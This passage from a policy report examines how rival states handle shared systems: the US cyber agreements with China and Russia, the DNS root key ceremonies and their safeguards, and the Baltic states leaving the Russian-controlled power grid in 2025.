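Signs of a revival in Chinese hacking appeared in 2017. That November the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-navigation equipment. Several security companies then reported new Chinese attacks on American businesses, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

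In November 2018 Joyce said publicly that China was violating the agreement, though he conceded that the matter was "not black and white". Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* reported that he dated the resurgence to the past year. This implies that China had kept its promise, at least in part, for about two years. On 20 December, when prosecutors announced the APT10 charges, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the hacking violated China's commitment, according to the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*.

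The APT10 case also shows how hard it is to prove a breach of this promise. The victims worked in industries from medical equipment to mining, which suggests a commercial motive. But according to the Justice Department's announcement, Rosenstein said the hackers gave "China's intelligence service access to sensitive business information". To prove a breach, the United States would also have to show that the theft was meant to help Chinese companies, and an intelligence service can always claim another purpose.

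By then the penalty had lost some of its force. The Trump administration had planned to sanction Chinese organisations that benefited from the hacking but held back to protect its trade talks with Beijing, according to *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a news report reposted by Miller Politics. Xi could avoid punishment in 2015 by making a promise, but in 2018 the United States already had tariffs on Chinese goods, and better behaviour in cyberspace alone would not have ended the trade war.

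### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

At a summit in Northern Ireland in June 2013, Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on ways to exchange information but did not promise to refrain from anything. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes three channels. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would share technical data about malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. Officials could send formal questions about an incident through the nuclear risk reduction centres, a link set up in 1987 and staffed around the clock. In a crisis, a secure voice line would connect the US cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

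If American engineers found malware in a power company's systems and traced it to servers in Russia, they could send the details to their Russian counterparts, who might recognise it as the work of a criminal gang. If that failed, the State Department could ask the Russian defence ministry about it, and if the malware caused a blackout, the White House could call Moscow. These channels were confidence-building measures, like the US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026.

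A new working group was to meet twice a year. Its title covered threats "to or in the use of" information technology. The PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) describes this wording as a compromise between the American concern with the security of networks and the Russian concern with what people publish on them. The group met in Washington in November 2013 but never held a second meeting, because the Obama administration froze its parent commission when the conflict over Ukraine began. The link between the nuclear centres remained in place.

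### Eight messages about an election

The United States first used that link for a cyber incident in October 2016, after concluding that Russia was behind the theft and publication of Democratic Party emails. American officials had already warned Moscow several times. The director of the CIA raised the matter with the head of Russia's security service in August, and Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China on 5 September. On 7 October the US government publicly blamed Russia, and Obama sent Putin a written warning through the Russian ambassador.

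Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she did not see using the hotline as an escalation. Its use answered Russia's frequent objection that Washington was not using the official channels. The hotline carries emails and attachments, not speech. According to NBC Philadelphia, Washington wrote in its 31 October message that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace, and that "We will hold Russia to those standards".

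The Senate committee counted eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The United States described the activity, including the scanning of state election systems, and later sent more technical information. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

The link worked technically, since messages arrived and Moscow answered. But its designers meant it to prevent misunderstanding, and Washington was using it to make an accusation, not to ask who had carried out the operation. The Americans learned little from Moscow's denial, because an innocent government would have sent one too.

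Rice believed the warnings had some effect, since Russia could have done more and apparently decided not to, but she acknowledged that nobody could be certain. She had helped to plan the warnings, and Russia may never have intended to disrupt the vote itself. Even if she was right, the hotline carried only one of at least five warnings, and White House officials thought Obama had delivered the message in September. On 29 December, after the election, Obama widened his 2015 sanctions order to cover election interference, and American agencies published a technical report on the Russian hacking.

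Putin and President Trump agreed in July 2017 to revive the working group, but Trump abandoned the idea within days after members of Congress attacked it. In September 2020 Putin proposed a wider package, including mutual guarantees not to interfere in elections and an agreement to prevent cyber incidents, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. According to the PIR Center, Washington showed no interest in the guarantees, partly because it expected Russia to admit its interference in 2016 and partly because it did not think anyone could verify compliance.

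### Sixteen sectors and the REvil arrests

Ransomware attacks led the United States and Russia to resume talks. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American East Coast. American officials suspected that the attackers were in Russia but did not blame the Russian government. President Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 sectors, from energy to water, that the United States defines as critical infrastructure. Biden said these should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021).

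The list was far broader than the promise of 2015. It came straight from American domestic policy, which also counts the defence industry and government facilities, both ordinary targets for spies, as critical infrastructure. Putin did not publicly accept the list. Officials later exchanged lists of what each country considered critical, and Russia said it was particularly interested in protecting military command systems, but they got little further.

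Biden was also vague about the penalty. He told reporters the United States would "respond with cyber" if Russia violated these norms, then said he had made no threats in the meeting. Asked whether he could trust Putin, he replied that the issue was "self-interest and verification of self-interest". He proposed testing Russia by whether it acted against ransomware criminals on its own territory, which outsiders could observe.

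A working group run by the American and Russian security councils had met online four times by mid-July. Shakirov recounts in *Mutual Warning* that the Americans concentrated on ransomware, while the Russians wanted to discuss Putin's broader proposals. American agencies also had to decide how much they could tell Russia about the suspects without exposing their sources, a small example of the transparency–security trade-off. Russian investigators complained that they were not getting enough evidence. Meanwhile, the attacks continued. A gang called REvil, which had hit the meat company JBS about two weeks before the summit, hit the software company Kaseya about two weeks after it.

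On 14 January 2022, Russia's Federal Security Service announced that it had arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil ransomware group at the request of the United States, RFE/RL reported. It searched 25 addresses and seized more than 426 million roubles, $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 luxury cars, according to MSSP Alert's *REvil Ransomware Arrests*. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official said one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack and credited the information that Washington had shared.

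Russia made the arrests less than six weeks before it invaded Ukraine, and it may have wanted to remind Washington what it stood to lose. The American official declined to speculate about the Kremlin's motives. But the PIR Center dates the renewed exchange of evidence to September 2021 at the latest, so Russia probably did not invent the case for the crisis, even if it timed the arrests to coincide with it. The results were modest. Prosecutors charged the men with illegal handling of means of payment, and by the summer security researchers had noticed REvil was active again on a smaller scale.

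The White House left the working group in March 2022, after the invasion, and closed the channel. Oleg Khramov, who led the Russian side, said Moscow had already sent proposals for jointly protecting both countries' critical infrastructure (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). In December 2025 he said cooperation against cybercriminals could resume if Washington wanted it (Interfax, *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*, 2025).

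### What each deal lacked

| | US–China, 2015 | US–Russia, 2013 | US–Russia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Narrow, with one agreed text | None | Broad American list, no agreed text |
| Can the victim observe a breach? | The theft often, the motive rarely | No promise to breach | The attack usually, the state's role rarely |
| Penalty | Sanctions already in preparation | None | Unspecified cyber response |
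| Political relations | Worsened sharply in 2018 | Broke down in 2014 | Broke down in 2022 |

The agreement with China had a narrow promise and a credible penalty, and neither Russian deal had either. It was also unusually easy to monitor because evidence of theft lies in the victim's own network. American companies could look for it without inspecting anything in China, which avoided most of the trade-off between transparency and security. Repeated thefts are also more likely to be discovered than a single one. If each has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, independently of the others, a government that carries out 50 has a 92 per cent chance of being caught at least once. A single attack on a power grid gives the victim only one chance to detect it, and the damage may already be done by then.

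The Russian measures included an emergency line that was always staffed, which the Chinese agreement lacked. In an accident involving automated control, governments would need such a line more than a twice-yearly meeting of ministers. But good political relations lasted less than a year after each of the Russian deals. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States had imposed such heavy sanctions on Russia that it had little left to threaten over hacking.

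The link between the American and Russian nuclear centres was still available in 2016, despite the break of 2014, but the White House closed the 2021 channel with Russia within weeks of the invasion. Both governments needed the nuclear link for other reasons, chiefly to notify each other about missiles, whereas the 2021 channel existed only for cooperation that Washington no longer wanted.

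## How the internet's root key is shared

The United States, Russia and China rely on the same list of internet domains, which kept working for all three when their cyber agreements failed. The list is the root of the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It names every top-level domain, such as .com, .ru and .cn, and the servers that handle each one. To find a .ru website, an internet provider's computer, called a resolver, looks up .ru on a root server, then looks up the site on the .ru servers.

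The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, is responsible for the list. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) does the daily work, which is still called by its older name, IANA. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who does what. The manager of a top-level domain requests a change, PTI checks the request, and the American company Verisign edits the list. Twelve organisations then publish it on the root servers but have no power to alter it.

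Since 2010 the list has also had a digital signature, which lets resolvers detect tampering. Only the holder of a private key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Verisign signs the list with a working key that it replaces every quarter. The root key signs only the set of keys that resolvers should accept, including Verisign's. Resolvers store the public half of the root key and can trace every other signature back to it. A thief with the private half could approve a false working key and use it to sign a false list, but would still have to get that list to the victims' resolvers.

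### A key ceremony

Verisign's key does the daily signing, so the root key can stay offline except at about four ceremonies a year. Two sites store the root key, one in El Segundo, California, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia (Davies, *Root KSK Management in 2020*, 2020). At each site, the key is inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. The devices can destroy the key if they detect interference, according to a volunteer's account in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

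A month or two before a ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next quarter (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). On the day, ICANN staff meet at least three of the site's seven volunteers, an outside auditor and a Verisign representative (IANA, *Key Ceremony Roles*). One staff member opens a safe containing the devices, and another opens a safe full of deposit boxes. Each volunteer has one box, which contains their smart card in a tamper-evident bag and opens only with two keys, the volunteer's and one held by the staff member in charge.

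The volunteers' three cards go into the device one at a time to activate it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on who can reach the cards. Staff load Verisign's file from removable media and check that it is genuine, for example by having Verisign's representative read out its digital fingerprint. The device then signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day period in the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. Finally, staff switch the device off, seal the equipment and cards in new bags and lock them away.

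IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the script, software and logs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) covers the ceremony held in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, which prepared for a rare replacement of the root key. Participants signed one set of keys for proceeding with the replacement and others for postponing or reversing it.

The change happened as planned on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reported no sign of widespread disruption. Four days later ICANN said it was assessing reports of problems with some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN had changed the key only once before, in October 2018. Every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key before a change, or its lookups start to fail. IANA therefore published the key 21 months in advance, according to its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.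 It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

### Splitting a secret

Activating the device takes any three of a site's seven volunteers. Five would have to stay away to prevent a ceremony, because that leaves only two. In general, if a task needs m people out of n, n − m + 1 must be absent to block it. Raising m makes it harder for a few people to misuse the key, but easier for a few to obstruct its use.

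A separate group of seven volunteers protects against the loss of the devices. They hold shares of the recovery key that decrypts the root key backups stored at each site. Rebuilding the recovery key takes five shares, so it could not be rebuilt if three were lost. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) tells each holder to keep the share in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and to prove once a year that they still have it. A thief who collected five shares would still need a backup from one of the sites.

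| | Signing at one site | Recovering the root key |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 7 | 7 others, for both sites |
| Needed to act | 3 | 5 |
| Absences that block | 5 | 3 |
| Where the cards are | In the site's safe | With the volunteers |

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two people should be able to recover it. A straight line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. Its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three, and each person receives one of these points. Any two people can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7, but one person can't, because a line from any starting height could pass through a single point. To require five people, the method uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which too few shares reveal nothing about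 the secret.

PTI estimates that if 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to misuse the key together is below one in a million. A rough calculation supports this. The chance that at least three of seven volunteers are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent. A plot would also need a dishonest person in each of four staff roles. If two people hold each role, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is just under 10 per cent. The chance of having enough dishonest volunteers and a dishonest person in all four roles is therefore about one in three million.

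This calculation assumes that people become dishonest independently of each other. A rival government would worry more that the US government could order all the staff to cooperate at once. If the staff obeyed, the volunteers would be the only remaining safeguard, and the chance of finding three willing to help would be about one in 270.

### What the volunteers cannot stop

The volunteers provide less protection against such an order than the three-of-seven rule suggests, because the staff can open the deposit boxes without them. Under IANA's 2022 procedure, staff are to force a box open if its key is unavailable. According to Davies, staff had already drilled out the boxes of two volunteers who had resigned.

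The pandemic tested the emergency rules in April 2020. Domain Incite reported that four of El Segundo's seven volunteers mailed their keys to different staff members and followed the ceremony by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that only seven people were in the building, and that they produced nine months of signatures instead of three. The volunteers cooperated, but ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) states that the sites "were expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster.

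ICANN chose, for good reason, to keep the system running even if that meant the volunteers had no firm veto. The signatures expire, and without a ceremony that spring, resolvers that check them would have begun to fail in July. If five volunteers could block a ceremony, they could cause a worldwide outage.

The volunteers' main role is to make misuse hard to hide. Davies writes that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it knows that someone has reached it. The ceremony is closer to shared oversight than to shared control, since the operator can act without the volunteers.

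The volunteers do not represent governments either. People from the technical community apply for the posts, and nobody with direct ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign is eligible. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current volunteers under 17 countries, including three under the United States. One volunteer listed under China has held a recovery share since 2010. Another, listed under Russia, served at El Segundo from 2010 to 2023, but nobody on the current list is Russian.

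The volunteers have no say over which domains are on the list. If Verisign deleted .ru, it could sign the shortened list with its working key, which the volunteers had already helped approve for the quarter. They would not be needed, and could not object, until the next ceremony.

### The end of the American contract

Until 2016, the US Commerce Department had to authorise each change to the list before Verisign made it. ICANN managed the list under a contract with the department. The US government described the authorisation as clerical, but it could have withheld approval.

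In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's first leaks about American surveillance, the department announced that it would give up this role, but insisted that no government or intergovernmental organisation should replace it. This ruled out the joint control by governments that Russia and China had argued for at the UN and elsewhere. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, they had supported a proposal to give all states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but its sponsors withdrew it.

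In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz and several Republican colleagues warned that the handover would help Russia, China and Iran censor the internet, and tried to stop it in Congress. Four states sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block the handover, and the contract expired at the end of 30 September 2016. ICANN now answers to a community of companies, engineers, civil-society groups and governments, and this community can remove its board. Governments also advise ICANN through a committee.

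Neither Russia nor China has gained the power to edit the list, so Cruz's prediction has not come true. But the handover only partly met the two countries' own objection. ICANN, PTI and Verisign are American organisations, and both key sites are in the United States. Nine of the twelve root server operators are also based there, including NASA and two parts of the US military. California law governs PTI's practice statement. When ICANN feared losing access to its sites in 2020, it asked the US government about special guidance to keep them open.

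Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked American courts for control of .ir, the country's internet domain, as payment. In August 2016 an appeals court refused because a transfer could harm everyone else who relied on the system. The court did not rule that it lacked authority over ICANN.

### Ukraine's request and the banks

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet domain .su. He also asked it to shut down root servers in Russia and to help cancel the security certificates of Russian websites. Ukraine argued that these measures would limit Russian propaganda and help users find reliable information.

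ICANN refused on 2 March. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, said that it had to remain neutral, that its mission did not include punishing countries, and that its rules did not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. ICANN also had no power over the certificates, and independent organisations ran most of the root servers. Cutting off .ru would have hurt many people besides the Russian government, including Russians who relied on independent websites and foreigners trying to reach them.

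On the same day, the European Union announced that it would exclude seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT also calls itself neutral, and its member banks own it. But it is a Belgian company and has to obey EU law, so it disconnected the banks on 12 March. It had done the same to Iranian banks in 2012.

ICANN's refusal therefore gives Russia only limited reassurance. It shows how ICANN responds to a foreign government's request, but not what it would do under a binding American order. SWIFT, for example, had to cut off Russian banks regardless of what its managers thought of Russia.

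Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had explained this danger in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks often concentrate around a few hubs because everyone gains from using the same ones. Any state with legal authority over a hub can then use it as a chokepoint. Governments had already used SWIFT for surveillance as well as exclusion. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained records of SWIFT messages to trace terrorist funding. By this argument, good management does not make a hub safe for a rival, and may even increase the danger by giving everyone less reason to build an alternative.

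The comparison with SWIFT has limits. Queries to the root servers reveal much less than payment records do, because resolvers store the addresses of the servers for each top-level domain and seldom need to query the root. A deleted domain is also easier to restore than a bank's access. Any network can keep an old copy of the list of top-level domains or use another list, whereas an excluded bank needs other banks to agree on a different channel.

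Deleting .ru would also do serious harm to the United States. The list is public, so everyone would notice at once, and the chance of detection in the repeated game, q, would be close to 1. Other governments would have a strong reason to set up their own roots, and the United States would lose the central position that made the threat possible. The prospect of these losses is a powerful deterrent in peacetime, but a weaker one in a major war, when a government may care much less about the future of a shared system.

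### Russia's fallback

Russia began preparing for disconnection years before 2022. In 2017 its Security Council asked the government to discuss a separate set of root servers with Brazil, India, China and South Africa. A "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019 and provided for a national domain name system, which stores its own copy of the information needed to find websites. Russian internet providers have had to use this system since 2021. Russian media reported tests in 2019 and 2021 of whether the country's internet could operate in isolation.

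If somebody removed .ru from the global list, Russian users could probably still reach Russian sites through this system. Foreign users would lose access unless their providers also ignored the deletion. Russia would still depend on foreign cables, software and services, so a copy of the list protects it against only one kind of disconnection.

The fallback also gives the Russian government its own chokepoint, because whoever runs the national system can change or withhold the answers that Russian users receive. National control does not prevent accidents either. In January 2024, a faulty signature in the .ru domain, which a Russian organisation manages, made many Russian websites unreachable for several hours.

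A fallback can make it easier for a rival to stay in a shared system, since being cut off would do less damage, but it also makes leaving easier. Russia has so far kept its fallback and stayed in the shared system, with its domains still on the common list.

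## The power grid the Baltic states shared with Russia until 2025

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Soviet Union in 1991, but their power grids stayed synchronized with Russia's until February 2025. They remained so after the three countries joined NATO and through almost three years of full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia could prepare for disconnection from the internet fairly easily by keeping a separate copy of its root list, but leaving a shared grid is harder because a country has to replace physical services that its neighbours supply from second to second.

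### Why generators turn in step

The large generators in an alternating-current grid pull on each other through the power lines and so turn in step. In Europe, they keep the current at about 50 hertz (cycles per second). Grids that share one frequency form a synchronous area. When a power station fails, the other generators slow slightly under the extra load, and the frequency falls across the whole area. Automatic controllers at other power stations detect the fall and raise output within seconds, before any operator could approve it. Operators in the area therefore depend on each other to control the frequency, as the *Baltic Load-Frequency Control block concept document* (2020) by Elering, AST and Litgrid explains. These companies run the high-voltage grids of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, respectively.

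A simple formula gives the size of the fall:

change in frequency = lost power ÷ stiffness of the system

A grid's stiffness is the loss of power, in megawatts (MW), that would move its frequency by one hertz. It grows with the number of generators that respond. For example, losing 500 MW would move a system with a stiffness of 25,000 MW per hertz by 0.02 hertz, which customers would not notice. The same loss would move an isolated system with a stiffness of 1,000 MW per hertz by 0.5 hertz, from 50 hertz to 49.5. According to AST's *System management*, the normal range in the Baltic states is 49.8 to 50.2 hertz. A second loss of that size would take the isolated system to 49 hertz, the point at which automatic equipment in continental Europe starts cutting off customers to prevent a collapse.

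The formula gives the frequency at which the grid settles before slower reserves bring it back to 50 hertz. The frequency can dip lower in the first few seconds, especially if there are few heavy spinning machines whose momentum slows the fall.

The same figures show how much help a small country gets from a large neighbour. Suppose Baltic generators contribute 1,000 of the 25,000 MW per hertz. If a 500 MW Baltic power station fails, the other Baltic generators add only 20 MW in the first response, and the remaining 480 MW comes from across the border. Alone, the Baltic states would have to replace all 500 MW within seconds. Small states accept dependence on a large neighbour, even one they distrust, because they need this help.

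Direct-current cables carry power between two grids without tying them to one frequency. The Baltic states had such cables to Finland and Sweden, so they could buy Nordic electricity while still relying on Russia to keep their frequency stable.

### What Moscow controlled

On 7 February 2001, the grid operators of Belarus, Russia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed the BRELL agreement, named after the countries' initials, to run their systems in parallel. Each country kept control of its own power stations and lines. Elering, AST and Litgrid's *Baltic TSOs' report on balancing in accordance with the Article 60(1)* (2026) records that the agreement required the Baltic operators to keep 100 MW of emergency reserve ready. From 2018, they also worked together to keep their combined surplus or shortage of power close to zero.

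Russia centrally controlled the grid's frequency, according to Elering's *Baltic TSOs have sent a notice on decoupling from Russia-controlled electricity system* (2024). Russia also supplied the reserves that respond first to a fault, according to *Baltic Synchronisation*, a 2016 planning document. Control of the BRELL grid was therefore not shared, because the other members depended on Russia for these functions. Juozaitis (2024), writing for NATO's energy security centre, adds that this central position gave Moscow detailed, current information about the Baltic grids.

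Any party could leave BRELL with six months' notice, and the others could not stop it or claim compensation. Russia could also have switched off the connecting lines without warning. Juozaitis points out that Russia could have done this when the largest Baltic power station or a cable to Scandinavia was out of service. The Baltic grid would then have become a small isolated system, where losing one large generator of up to 400 MW could cause deep swings in frequency. Elering estimated that a three-day blackout across the three countries would cost €2.3 billion.

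Moscow faces one allegation of failing to help, from spring 2019, when blackouts in Latvia coincided with the shutdown of the cables to Finland and Sweden. *Baltic States Must Remain on the Same Frequency in Energy Security* (2021), published by the Estonian research centre ICDS, claims that the dispatch centre in Moscow should have sent reserves but "just sat back and watched", and that Poland's operator supplied them instead. The article suggests that Russia was testing how much strain the Baltic grids could take. It offers no operator's records to support this, and a slow or confused response could look the same from outside.

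### Why Russia also needed the connection

Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Lithuania and Poland, has no land border with the rest of Russia. Until 2005 its own power stations met less than a tenth of its demand, and the rest came from mainland Russia through Lithuanian lines. A large gas-fired station, completed in 2010, gave it more electricity than it needed, but its grid still could not run safely on its own. In August 2013 a fault on the line from that station cut power to about a third of Kaliningrad's population. Electricity from Lithuania restored the system after 45 minutes.

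Mainland Russia needed the Baltic lines too, because they were part of a ring that carried power between its north-western and central regions. ICDS concludes that for most of the period after 1991, Russia could not have used the grid as a weapon without endangering the power supply to some of its most populous areas.

Russia showed less restraint with oil. In 2006 it closed the pipeline that supplied a Lithuanian refinery, officially for repairs, and had not reopened it by 2021. The NATO Energy Security Centre of Excellence's *Baltic States Synchronization with Continental European Network* (2021) attributes the difference to mutual dependence, which existed in electricity but not in oil and gas. The comparison supports this explanation, but the difference may also exist because closing a pipeline is a milder act than risking a blackout in three NATO countries.

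### Russia prepares first

The Baltic prime ministers made joining the continental European grid a common goal in 2007. Juozaitis reports that Russian officials did not at first believe it was possible, but Russia began preparing in 2014 and 2015. It built new lines that bypassed the Baltic states and increased the transmission capacity between its north-western and central regions by half. In Kaliningrad, it built four power stations and brought in a ship that could receive liquefied gas, in case supplies through Lithuania stopped. In May 2019, Kaliningrad's grid ran on its own for 72 hours, including normal working days.

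Juozaitis estimates that the power stations and the ship cost about €2.1 billion, more than the €1.5 billion then expected for the entire Baltic project. Russia evidently also valued independence highly, since it spent this much even though the European Commission's research centre had outlined a way to make Kaliningrad self-sufficient for roughly €530 million.

Russia needed these investments to protect Kaliningrad if the Baltic states left, but they would also let it cut off the Baltic states with little harm to itself. An outside observer could not tell from a new power station which purpose mattered more. *The Geopolitics of Power Grids* (Tuohy, Jermalavičius et al., 2018), a study that Elering supported, warned that Russia intended to be ready for a separation four to five years before the Baltic states were.

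In the foreword to Elering's *Security of Supply Report 2018 Extract* (2018), its chairman, Taavi Veskimägi, wrote that Estonia could technically have stayed in the Russian system without much harm, but "we can't trust the one in the driver's seat". He accepted that mutual dependence had once protected everyone, but argued that Russia's new lines had largely ended that dependence.

### The separation of February 2025

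*Baltic Synchronisation* reports that a feasibility study by the Baltic operators in 2012 and 2013 found that the costs of leaving the shared grid exceeded the benefits and that no conventional technical or economic reason justified the change. The three countries, Poland and the European Commission still agreed in 2018 to go ahead, with a target of 2025. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators signed an agreement to make the change in February 2025, according to *Baltic TSOs signed an agreement for synchronisation* (2023), published by Lithuania's Ministry of Energy.

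The Baltic operators told Russia and Belarus on 16 July 2024 that they would not extend BRELL when it expired on 7 February 2025. Russia could have retaliated by cutting them off early, and Elering (2024) wrote that the probability of a unilateral cut-off had grown substantially. To reduce the danger, the operators had arranged an emergency connection to the continental grid. By July 2024 they could have used it at any moment, though it would have been much more expensive to run than the Russian system.

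Russia let the agreement expire. At 9.09 on 8 February 2025, the Baltic operators disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids and, as a test, ran their three countries' grids on their own for about 29 hours. At 14.05 the next day they joined the continental grid through Poland. ENTSO-E (2025) announced that all electricity connections to Russia and Belarus had been permanently cut. According to PISM (2025), a Polish research institute, Kaliningrad has run as an electrical island since 8 February and can generate about twice the electricity it needs. Lithuania's Ministry of Energy reports in *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project* that the continental operators ended the trial period in November 2025 and confirmed that the Baltic states met the main technical requirements for a permanent connection.

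The project cost €1.6 billion, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Goodbye Lenin*. The European Union contributed about €1.2 billion and paid up to 75 per cent of eligible costs. The money paid for power lines, substations, control systems and synchronous condensers. Synchronous condensers are heavy spinning machines that don't generate electricity but whose momentum slows changes in frequency.

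### Prices and reliability since

The Baltic states also now have to pay for reserves that they obtained through the Russian system before they left it. Before 2025, the Estonian and Latvian operators had never bought reserve capacity, and Lithuania's had bought only one type. In the first joint auction, in February 2025, the three operators bought 1,257 MW, according to MNI's *POWER*, a market news report.

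Only 29 MW of this reserve capacity was the fastest type, because the rest of the continental grid now provides most of the response in the first few seconds after a fault. The Baltic states therefore still depend on larger neighbours for that response. They need much more of the slower reserves, partly because they have to correct their own shortages and partly because they connect to the continental grid by a single route through Poland and would have to run as an isolated grid again if it failed.

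Elering (2026) put Estonia's cost for keeping reserves available at €74 million from February to December 2025. The monthly bill peaked at €21 million in April and fell below €1 million in December, so the first months are a poor guide to the long-term cost. Elering paid the 2025 bill itself as an exceptional measure. It expected producers and consumers to pay €60 million in 2026, adding about €1.20 to the bill of a household using 250 kilowatt-hours. In Latvia, new batteries significantly reduced balancing costs, according to BB.LV's *How the Baltic States Survived the First Year After Disconnecting from BRELL* (2026).

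The effect on general electricity prices is harder to isolate. Latvia's average market price in February 2026 was €155 per megawatt-hour, the highest for any February, but Ignitis' *Electricity Market Overview* (2026) attributes this to cold weather and weak wind. In March, Baltic prices fell below German ones, according to Elenger's *Power market overview Q1 2026* (2026). The Baltic states had also stopped buying Russian electricity well before they disconnected, so disconnecting did not cut off cheap imports.

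Supply has remained reliable. BB.LV reported no unplanned outages in the first year, despite damage to cables between Estonia and Finland, and Litgrid (2026) said its reliability figures improved in 2025. One year is a short test, since the events a grid has to withstand are rare.

### Ukraine's faster exit

Ukraine left the same system with almost no time to prepare for the final step. Its grid operator, Ukrenergo, had agreed in 2017 to join the continental European grid, but first had to show that Ukraine's grid could run alone. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, Ukrenergo disconnected from Russia and Belarus for a planned three-day test. Russia invaded a few hours later, and Ukraine never reconnected to the Russian system. Ukraine and Moldova ran together in isolation until 16 March, when the European operators connected both countries about a year ahead of schedule.

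Ukraine had a much larger grid than the Baltic states, with several nuclear power stations, so it could absorb the loss of a generator more easily. Demand also fell as people fled and factories closed, which left spare capacity. Because of the war, the European operators accepted some technical risk and connected Ukraine in three weeks, before it had finished the usual preparations. They would normally have spent another year on checks. They limited trade at first.

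Sharing a frequency with Russia gave Ukraine only limited protection from attacks on its grid. Hackers blacked out parts of the country in 2015 and 2016, when most of its grid was still synchronized with Russia's, but those outages were too small to threaten Russian supplies. After Ukraine left the shared grid and connected to Europe's, Russia began attacking its power stations and substations with missiles and drones in October 2022. The European connection helped Ukraine import electricity to replace part of what it had lost.

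### Why the arrangement lasted and why the Baltic states left

In the repeated game, restraint depends on detecting a breach and punishing it later. On a shared grid, both can happen almost at once. If Russia had disconnected the lines, every operator would have noticed, and for many years the disturbance would have harmed Russia's own grid without anyone deciding to retaliate. Daily monitoring was also easy, because anyone can measure the frequency at an ordinary socket, and meters on the border lines recorded how much power crossed. The operators could therefore check whether a neighbour was taking more power than agreed without inspecting its power stations, which avoided much of the trade-off between transparency and security.

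Mutual dependence explains the last five years less well. By 2020 Kaliningrad's grid could run alone, and after the invasion of Ukraine the Baltic states stopped buying Russian electricity. Russia then had little trade left to protect, but it still did not cut them off. Running Kaliningrad in isolation costs more, which gave Russia a small reason to wait. Because the Baltic states had an emergency connection through Poland, a cut-off might cause only a short blackout and would speed up their departure from the shared grid. Russia may also have feared a wider conflict with NATO. No public evidence shows which of these reasons mattered most.

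The Baltic governments could not rely on any of them. If the only benefit of leaving was avoiding one three-day blackout that would cost €2.3 billion, then by a rough calculation the €1.6 billion project was worthwhile only if the chance of that blackout was at least 70 per cent. The EU paid about three-quarters, so the Baltic states and their partners had to find roughly €400 million, which lowered the threshold to about 17 per cent. Including the cost of reserves raises both thresholds. Veskimägi wrote that Estonia would have needed most of the investment within ten years even if it had stayed, which would lower them.

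The subsidy therefore made a large difference, and a small state without a rich bloc behind it might have stayed on the shared grid. The Baltic states could also join another large synchronous area whose members were allies and followed common European rules. They have since joined PICASSO, the automatic European balancing platform. They did not object to letting software outside their borders help balance their grids once Russia no longer controlled the frequency.

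## Automatic collision avoidance in aircraft and satellites

Airliners from rival states rely on each other's collision-avoidance units, and pilots must follow the units' instructions even when a human controller disagrees. Satellites from these states also have to avoid each other, increasingly by using autonomous software, but no treaty specifies which of two satellites should move.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

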